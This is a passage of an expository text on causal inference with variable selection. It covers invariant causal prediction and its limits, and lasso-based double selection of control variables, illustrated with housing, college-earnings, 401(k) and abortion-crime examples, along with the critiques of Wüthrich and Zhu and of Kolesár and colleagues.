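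Eight predictions is a small sample, and the result depended on the settings. With a looser requirement for model fit, nine of 21 predictions were correct. This is still far better than guessing but well below what the formal guarantee would suggest, probably because some of the guarantee's assumptions do not hold in yeast.

### Substitutes and empty answers

Variables that can substitute for one another are a problem for this method too. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) looked for causes of national fertility rates among nine variables, with continents as environments. Three sets of variables passed the test. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two combined infant mortality with various economic variables. No variable was in all three sets, so the method identified no causes.

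The two mortality rates are highly correlated and can often replace each other, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues report "defining sets". A defining set shares at least one member with every accepted set, and no smaller part of it does. The two mortality rates form one such set. If the method's assumptions hold, at least one of them is a direct cause of fertility with 90% probability, though the data aren't enough to tell which. When the researchers varied only one of the rates, some accepted models predicted no change in fertility, but every accepted model predicted an increase when they raised both together.

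They also predicted how fertility had changed between 1973 and 2008 on continents left out of the analysis. Their intervals were designed to contain the true change at least 90% of the time and did so 95% of the time, compared with 71% for a random forest's intervals. But intervals based on just the average change elsewhere contained it 88% of the time, so good coverage is only weak evidence that the method had found the right causes.

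### Objections to the method

For housing, the hardest condition to meet is that the environment must not affect the outcome directly. Census regions are an obvious choice of environment, but land prices differ between regions and the data do not record them. The same house would have a different value in each region, so the tests would probably reject every set of variables. Peters and colleagues return no variables in that case. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) returns all of them, because there is no accepted set to rule any out. A reader could mistake this result for a finding that every variable is a cause.

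Peters and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they studied what causes pupils to complete a university degree. They compared pupils who lived near a four-year college with those who lived further away, and assumed that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree. That assumption is doubtful, because Mullainathan and Spiess mention several studies that use closeness to a college as a source of variation in schooling, which only works if closeness affects schooling. The study by Peters and colleagues also shows that the method may return little, since 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of variables passed, and only the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree had effects clearly different from zero.

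Unmeasured confounders are less damaging than one might expect. Often no set passes, and the method returns nothing. Peters and colleagues also prove that, under some further assumptions, any variables it does return are at least indirect causes. But a curved relation can lead to a worse mistake if the tests assume straight lines. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give this example, in which x₁ shifts between environments and all the noise terms have the same variance:

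y = x₁ + 0.5x₁² + noise

x₂ = y − x₁ + 0.5x₁² + noise

Here x₂ is an effect of the outcome y. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that x₂ equals x₁² plus noise, so a linear regression can use x₂ to approximate the curve. Only the set containing both variables passes, so the method wrongly returns x₂ as a cause. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that this happens only when the numbers are finely tuned. They also offer tests that allow for curves, but no such test has a guaranteed error rate without further assumptions.

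Testing every set of variables is also computationally impractical. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) notes that the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 150 variables have more than 10⁴⁵ subsets. Limiting the search to sets of at most three variables would leave about 563,000. Peters and colleagues suggest using the lasso first to reduce the number of variables. The guarantee then holds only if the lasso keeps every direct cause with high probability, and the housing experiment gives reason to doubt that it would. In the earlier example of two equally relevant variables with a correlation of 0.95, the lasso dropped one of them in 57% of samples.

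### What selected sets are good for

The selected variables can still suggest reasonable hypotheses. Yu and Kumbier recommend using predictability and stability to rank findings for follow-up experiments, and they don't expect statistical analysis to replace those experiments. They report that earlier experiments had confirmed 80% of the pairwise interactions between biological molecules found by one method based on random forests. This is encouraging, but the figure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of randomly chosen pairs had also been confirmed to interact.

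Pfister and colleagues combined stability selection with a comparison of environments to look for genes related to cholesterol production, using measurements of 3,939 genes from mice on low-fat and high-fat diets. Many of the frequently selected genes were already known to belong to the cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one, which makes the unfamiliar genes that were also selected often more promising candidates for laboratory work.

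Screening features before an experiment requires a different kind of list from the one stability selection produces. A developer who can afford five trial renovations loses one trial if a selected feature has no effect, but never tests a valuable feature that is missing from the list. The developer should therefore tolerate some false selections and keep substitutes together, as the elastic net tends to do. Background knowledge can rule out other candidates without a trial, such as a tax bill that the city calculates from the home's value.

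Variable selection can also be useful after an experiment. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) uses it to find effect modifiers, which are characteristics of people or homes that are associated with a larger or smaller treatment effect. In 30 of its 34 simulated experiments, a coin flip determines who gets the treatment. This randomisation justifies a causal conclusion about the treatment, but not about the modifiers. For example, if new kitchens add more value in older homes, a developer can use age to decide where to install them, even though age may only be a proxy for the condition of the old kitchen. Estimating the effect of one chosen treatment without an experiment is a separate task, in which the lasso can help choose the control variables.

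The safest use of a selected set is to describe the prediction formula itself. A mortgage lender whose formula leaves out dining rooms can stop collecting data on them without changing its valuations. If the formula includes the tax bill, the lender knows to refit it when the city changes its tax rate.

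## Using the lasso to choose control variables

An economist who wants to know the effect of one variable, the treatment, doesn't have to interpret the coefficients on the other variables. Those are controls, included so that the regression compares homes that are alike apart from the treatment. If the lasso selects bedrooms as a control in one sample and bathrooms in another, the difference matters only if it changes the estimated effect of the treatment.

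### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose the treatment is the amount an owner has recently spent on renovation, and this spending has no effect on a home's log value. Owners spend more in rich neighbourhoods, and neighbourhood income does raise values. Income is then a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The true regression is

log value = α · renovation + β · income + noise

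If the economist leaves income out, the coefficient on renovation settles in large samples at

α + β · δ

where δ is the slope from a regression of income on renovation. The term β · δ is the omitted-variable bias. With α = 0, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, the bias is 0.08. If all the variables are standardised and there are 5,000 homes, the standard error is about 0.014, so the economist would report an effect almost six standard errors from zero where there is none.

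A single lasso can lead to this mistake. Suppose the economist fits the lasso to log value with both variables, but doesn't penalise renovation, so it stays in the model. Renovation picks up most of the effect of income. The covariance of income with the unexplained part of log value is then only 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.036, and with λ at 0.05 the lasso drops income in about 95% of samples.

Dropping income is reasonable for prediction, since it would explain only another 0.4% of the variance. But an ordinary regression with both variables would typically give income a t-statistic of about 4, far larger than chance would usually produce. The lasso acts like a conservative t-test when there is only one candidate control, as Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2013) explain in the *Supplementary Appendix* to their paper on treatment effects. In this example, it keeps income only if the t-statistic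 is above about 5.9.

### Confidence intervals after selection

Many analysts use the lasso to select controls, run an ordinary regression with them, and report the usual 95% interval. That interval would be right if they had chosen the controls before seeing the data.

Raising β to 0.139 makes the lasso drop income in half of all samples. The estimated effect of renovation centres on 0.11 in those samples and slightly below zero in the rest, so its distribution has two humps. The true effect is zero, and the usual interval contains it in slightly under half of samples.

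*Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007) shows that no method can reliably estimate this distribution from the data whatever the true coefficients are, which makes it hard to build a better interval this way. The difficulty arises because the distribution's shape depends on β. The lasso drops income in about 79% of samples if β is 0.12, and in about 18% if β is 0.16. The standard error of β is about 0.024, so a sample of 5,000 homes is often too small to distinguish the two cases.

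Enough data would settle the choice of variables for any particular β, but at every sample size there are other values of β for which the choice is still uncertain. Leeb and Pötscher reach the same conclusion about the distribution of the estimate given the selected model in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*

### Double selection

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012) proposed a way round this problem in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, which appeared in a journal in 2014. Their method, double selection, works as follows:

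1. Fit a lasso that predicts the treatment from the candidate controls, and note which ones it selects.
2. Fit another lasso that predicts the outcome from the same controls, leaving out the treatment.
3. Add any controls that background knowledge suggests are important, as long as they don't greatly outnumber the selected ones.
4. Run an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment and every control from steps 1 to 3, and use its coefficient and standard error for the treatment.

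The final regression has no penalty, so it doesn't shrink the estimated effect. Belloni and colleagues set λ with a formula rather than by cross-validation. The formula is designed to keep out irrelevant variables, and it gives a λ of about 0.056 for 150 standardised controls, 5,000 homes and noise of variance 1.

In the renovation example, the covariance between income and the treatment is 0.8, many times the penalty, so the treatment lasso selects income in every sample. The final estimate then centres on zero, with a standard error of about 0.024.

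Double selection doesn't need to find the true set of controls, because a confounder that both lassos miss is usually only weakly related to the treatment and to the outcome, and the bias from omitting it is the product of those two coefficients. Suppose both coefficients are 0.03. Each lasso will probably miss the confounder, but the bias is only 0.0009, about 6% of a standard error of 0.014. An irrelevant control that one of the lassos selects by chance also does little harm, though it makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

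Small biases can add up, however. Fifty uncorrelated confounders of this kind would produce a bias of up to 0.045, more than three standard errors. The method therefore relies on sparsity, here the assumption that a small number s of the p controls is enough to predict both the treatment and the outcome well. The theory requires

s · log p / √n

to be close to zero. For a housing subset with 150 controls and 5,180 homes, this quantity is 0.35 if s is 5 and 3.5 if s is 50.

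Belloni and colleagues proved that, under sparsity and some technical conditions, the usual confidence intervals after double selection become accurate in large samples, whatever the coefficients' values and even when the lassos make selection mistakes. Single selection does not guarantee this accuracy for all coefficient values. In 10,000 simulated datasets, the distribution of estimates from single selection had two humps, while the estimates from double selection closely followed a normal curve.

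Researchers still use the method. For example, *The congestion cost of electricity trade* (2026) uses it to select controls in a study of the cost of managing congestion in the German power grid.

Before running the two lassos, the economist has to remove any candidate variables that are consequences of the treatment or the outcome, such as the property tax bill, because both lassos would readily select them. Double selection also can't adjust for a confounder that the survey didn't record.

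### Double machine learning

Double machine learning extends the idea to other prediction methods. It takes its name from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017). The analyst predicts the outcome and the treatment from the controls, for example with random forests, and subtracts each prediction from the actual value to get a residual. Regressing the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals gives the estimated effect. To avoid overfitting, the analyst usually predicts each observation with models fitted to other observations.

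Chetverikov, Sørensen and Tsyvinski (2026) explain in *Triple/Double-Debiased Lasso* why this method works with imperfect predictions. A small error in either prediction has no first-order effect on the estimate, a property called Neyman orthogonality. The remaining error is mainly the product of the two prediction errors, as when both lassos miss the same confounder. If each prediction is off by 0.1, the estimate is off by roughly 0.01.

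Selecting controls and estimating coefficients can still be separate steps. In simulations, *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) found that refitting the models without shrinkage on the controls that either lasso had selected generally left less confounding bias than using the lasso's shrunken coefficients directly.

### When one control can replace another

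For prediction, it hardly matters which of two close substitutes the lasso selects. For estimating an effect it can matter more. Suppose the economist controls for a substitute with correlation ρ to neighbourhood income, such as average rent, and the substitute is related to renovation and to home values only through income. The remaining bias is

β · δ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²δ²)

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.8 as before, this gives:

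| Control in the regression | Bias in the effect of renovation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.080 |
| Substitute, correlation 0.54 | 0.070 |
| Substitute, correlation 0.80 | 0.049 |
| Substitute, correlation 0.95 | 0.018 |
| Substitute, correlation 0.99 | 0.004 |
| Neighbourhood income | 0 |

A substitute with a correlation of 0.80 still leaves more than half of the bias. At a correlation of 0.95, the bias is slightly smaller than the standard error with 5,000 homes, but it would be the main source of error in a much larger survey.

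Replacing a confounder with a substitute is harmless if the part of the confounder that the substitute misses is unrelated to the treatment or has no effect on the outcome. If the number of bathrooms is a confounder in a study of whether new plumbing raises home values, the number of bedrooms would be a poor substitute, because homes with many bathrooms for their number of bedrooms also have more plumbing to replace. The same substitution might make no difference in a study of new roofs.

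Double selection partly protects against this because the treatment lasso tends to select whichever variable better predicts the treatment. In the plumbing study, it would normally select bathrooms. The two lassos are most likely to select a substitute instead of the confounder when the substitute predicts both the treatment and the outcome almost as well. The remaining bias is then usually small.

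The protection doesn't cover substitutes that the treatment changes. If the treatment is adding a bedroom, controlling for the age of the home is safe, but controlling for floor area removes part of the effect the economist wants to measure.

### College selectivity and earnings

In *Machine Labor*, Angrist and Frandsen (2019) give a real example where the controls changed a great deal. They used data on 14,238 American graduates to ask whether attending an elite college raises later earnings. Graduates of private colleges earned about 21 log points (24%) more than graduates of public ones. But applicants to elite colleges tend to be more ambitious, and those admitted more able.

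Following an earlier study by Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger, Angrist and Frandsen compared graduates who had applied to, and been admitted by, similar sets of colleges. Such a set can be described in many ways, including by the average test score at the colleges, the score at the most selective one, and the number of rejections. With interactions, they had 384 candidate controls, and they applied double selection with three ways of choosing λ. The table gives the estimated effects on log earnings of attending a private college and of attending one that a college guide rated "highly competitive" or better, with the number of controls in brackets.

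| Method | Private college | Highly competitive college |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.212 (0) | 0.225 (0) |
| Personal characteristics only | 0.139 (10) | 0.153 (10) |
| Double selection, λ from a formula | 0.038 (18) | 0.068 (17) |
| Double selection, cross-validated λ | 0.020 (100) | 0.051 (185) |
| Double selection, cross-validated λ, other software | 0.040 (112) | 0.073 (106) |
| Least squares, all usable controls | 0.017 (303) | 0.053 (303) |

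The number of controls varied by a factor of six for private colleges and eleven for highly competitive ones. For each type of college, the estimated effects varied by about 0.02, which is well within their standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. When the treatment was the college's average test score, the number of controls ranged from 24 to 151, but the estimated effect of an extra 100 points ranged only from −0.013 to −0.009.

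Angrist and Frandsen conclude that double selection is a useful check on whether a result depends on a convenient choice of controls. They also warn against interpreting the coefficients of the controls, because the selected set changed so much.

Single selection, which runs a lasso on the outcome alone, was less dependable. With one choice of λ, it kept only one control, and the estimated effect of a highly competitive college was 0.22, almost the same as with no controls.

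This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. The selected sets changed because λ changed, while the graduates stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen in a new sample. There were also 47 graduates for every usable control. Least squares with all the usable controls gave similar estimates and was about as precise, so the lasso wasn't needed to get the estimate.

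### Confounders that both lassos miss

Wüthrich and Zhu (2019) found in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* that double selection can be biased even in large samples. They simulated 10,000 observations with a treatment that had no effect and 4,000 independent controls, five of which were relevant. When each relevant control had a standardised coefficient of 0.05 in both the treatment and the outcome equation, both lassos nearly always missed all five. By the omitted-variable formula, the resulting bias is about 0.012, or 1.2 standard errors, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true effect about 77% of the time. When the coefficients were 0.15, the lassos selected all five controls and the bias disappeared.

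The bias is largest when confounders are just too weak for the lassos to select. With 500 observations and 200 controls, five of them confounders, Wüthrich and Zhu found only a small bias when the confounders' coefficients were 0.05. At 0.15, the lassos still missed all five, which implies a bias of about 0.10, more than twice the standard error. At 0.5, they selected all five.

The λ in these examples is rather high because it comes from an older formula. For the larger simulation, that formula gives at least 0.08, while the newer formula of Belloni and colleagues gives about 0.05. With the lower λ, each lasso would select roughly half of the relevant controls whose coefficients are 0.05. But Wüthrich and Zhu also tested a version of the newer formula in smaller samples. The bias was as much as twice the standard deviation of the estimates with 200 observations and was still comparable to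 it with 1,000.

Lowering λ is not a reliable fix. Halving it worked well when the true effect was zero but led to bias in some simulations where the effect was nonzero.

Wüthrich and Zhu then used data on 9,915 American households to estimate how much eligibility for a 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan, adds to a household's wealth. Eligible households were about $35,700 richer on average. With 167 controls for income, age, education and other characteristics, the estimated effect of eligibility was $6,624 using double selection and $6,752 using least squares, both with standard errors of about $2,070. The double-selection estimate changed to $6,432 when λ was multiplied by 0.5 and to $7,475 when it was multiplied by 1.5.

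To see what a smaller survey would have shown, the researchers drew random samples of 400, 800 and 1,600 households, 2,000 times each, and compared the average estimate with the one from the full data. Double selection could be substantially biased in these samples, and the size of the bias depended heavily on λ. As the samples grew, the standard deviation sometimes fell faster than the bias, so an analyst with only 1,600 households could report a narrow interval centred on the wrong value.

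### Estimates that depend on coding

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard raise a different objection in *The Fragility of Sparsity* (revised May 2026). Whether a set of controls is sparse depends on how the analyst codes them.

Suppose homes in the West are worth 0.3 more in log value than similar homes in the other three census regions, which don't differ from one another. A regression needs a yes-or-no variable for every region except one, the omitted category. If the Midwest is omitted, only the West's coefficient is nonzero, but if the West is omitted, the other three coefficients are all −0.3. Least squares gives the same predictions and treatment effect in both cases, but the lasso has to estimate one nonzero coefficient in the first case and three in the second. With 50 states instead of four regions, the number of nonzero coefficients could be one or 49, depending on which state is omitted.

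Other routine choices, such as whether to subtract the mean from a variable before squaring it, have similar effects. Kolesár and colleagues varied these choices in three published applications. One was Belloni and colleagues' illustration of double selection, based on John Donohue and Steven Levitt's study of whether legal abortion reduced crime in the United States. The data contain 12 yearly changes for each of 48 states, or 576 observations. The controls form 303 columns, nine of which are redundant because the others determine them. There are about 3 trillion ways to choose which nine to drop, and the choice does not affect least squares.

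The table gives the estimates for the three crime outcomes and for Andreas Ferrara's study of whether deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers. Like Belloni and colleagues, Ferrara selects controls twice, but he uses t-statistics instead of the lasso. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome | Least squares | Double selection, original coding | Range when other redundant columns are dropped |
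|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 |
| Property crime | −0.154 (0.223) | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 to −0.054 |
| Murder | 2.240 (2.819) | −0.131 (0.146) | −0.225 to −0.061 |
| Black workers in semi-skilled jobs | 0.118 (0.126) | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.657 |

The coding can determine whether a result is statistically significant. The largest estimate for property crime is three standard errors from zero, and the smallest is about one. When Kolesár and colleagues also varied the number they subtracted from the variables before taking powers, the estimate for violent crime ranged from −0.239 to 0.107, so even its sign depended on these choices.

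These ranges come from extreme choices among many codings, and a typical pair would differ less. But readers usually can't judge whether a coding was sensible. Kolesár and colleagues surveyed the 50 most-cited empirical papers that cite methods of this kind. Of the 47 that used the methods, 76% didn't specify in the text how the controls were coded.

### Testing for sparsity

An analyst could look for a coding that makes the controls sparse, if one exists. Kolesár and colleagues developed two kinds of test for whether a given coding does this. The first compares the treatment effects estimated by double selection and by least squares. If sparsity holds, the two estimates should differ only by as much as the lower precision of least squares allows. The second compares how well the lasso and least squares fit the data, separately for the outcome and the treatment. If sparsity holds, the controls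 that the lasso leaves out should improve the fit only slightly more than they would by chance.

Under the original codings, at least one of three tests rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three applications. Running three tests per outcome makes an occasional false rejection likely, but each of those six outcomes had at least one p-value below 0.5%. For five outcomes, at least one test rejected sparsity under every coding tried.

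The evidence against sparsity is particularly strong in Ferrara's data. The double selection estimate is more than four times as large as the least squares estimate, which has the smaller standard error and so can't be dismissed as noise. For violent crime, the two estimates are compatible only because the least squares estimate is so imprecise, and the evidence against sparsity comes from the controls' relation to abortion rates.

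The tests are also relevant to researchers who report double selection next to least squares as a robustness check, as they often do. Kolesár and colleagues point out that if the two estimates disagree, the more likely reason is that the sparsity assumption fails, because least squares with all the controls doesn't require it.

### When to use least squares

Kolesár and colleagues advise researchers to use least squares with all the controls unless these are nearly as numerous as the observations, or more so. They calculate that, when the noise has constant variance and the controls are reasonably balanced, a method that exploits sparsity can reduce the standard error at most to

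√(1 − p/n)

times that of least squares. For a housing subset, with 150 controls and 5,180 homes, this is 0.985, a saving of 1.5%. With one control for every five observations, the saving is about 11%.

Most published uses fall in this range. Among the 35 papers for which Kolesár and colleagues could work out the ratio of controls to observations, about 62% of the regressions had fewer than one control per five observations, and only one paper had more controls than observations. They recommend standard errors designed for many controls, because the usual ones can be wrong when p is a large share of n. Wüthrich and Zhu also found in simulations that least squares with such standard errors was unbiased and gave accurate intervals, though somewhat wider ones than double selection.

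In the abortion data, however, least squares is nearly useless. Its 95% interval for violent crime runs from about −1.47 to 1.49, so a one-unit rise in the abortion measure, about one standard deviation across states in 1997, could have reduced violent crime by 77% or more than quadrupled it. The interval is this wide because the 294 remaining controls explain about 99.8% of the variation in the yearly changes in abortion rates, leaving almost no variation for estimating an effect.

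Defenders of double selection can fairly reply that any informative answer from these data needs a further assumption, and that double selection at least chooses the controls by a stated rule. Donohue and Levitt used eight controls besides state and year effects, which amounts to assuming that the rest of the list doesn't matter. Chernozhukov, Gentzkow and colleagues point out more generally in their lecture slides, *High-Dimensional Methods*, that every estimate of a treatment effect involves choosing variables or restricting them in some other way.

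Kolesár and colleagues accept that least squares becomes too noisy when there are about as many controls as observations, but they ask researchers in that position to explain why their particular coding should be sparse. This would be hard to do for violent crime. With about one control for every two observations, double selection should reduce the standard error by at most about 30% according to their formula, but the reported reduction is 85%. The formula is only approximate for these data, but a gap this large suggests that the lassos left out many controls that together help predict abortion rates.

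Some of the problems have partial remedies. Wüthrich and Zhu suggest checking that the estimate stays about the same when λ is raised, and adding controls based on theory. *Estimation in high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) replaces the lasso with another selection method, Autometrics. Chetverikov, Sørensen and Tsyvinski add a third step that also removes much of the error from the product of the two lassos' mistakes. In one of their simulations, this raised the coverage of nominal 95% intervals from about 67% to about 92% and made the intervals only slightly longer. Some versions of the lasso don't depend on which category is omitted, but Kolesár and colleagues note that they are hard to extend to interactions and to redundant columns like those in the abortion data.

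The two sides disagree less about violent crime than their estimates suggest. Belloni and colleagues never presented double selection as confirming that abortion reduced crime. In the 2012 version of their paper, the lassos selected between eight and 14 controls, including each state's initial abortion rate, and the estimated effects became imprecise. Belloni and colleagues concluded that the data could not separate the effect of abortion from other lasting differences between states. Across all the choices of redundant columns that Kolesár and colleagues tried, even the lowest and highest estimates for violent crime are less than two standard errors from zero.
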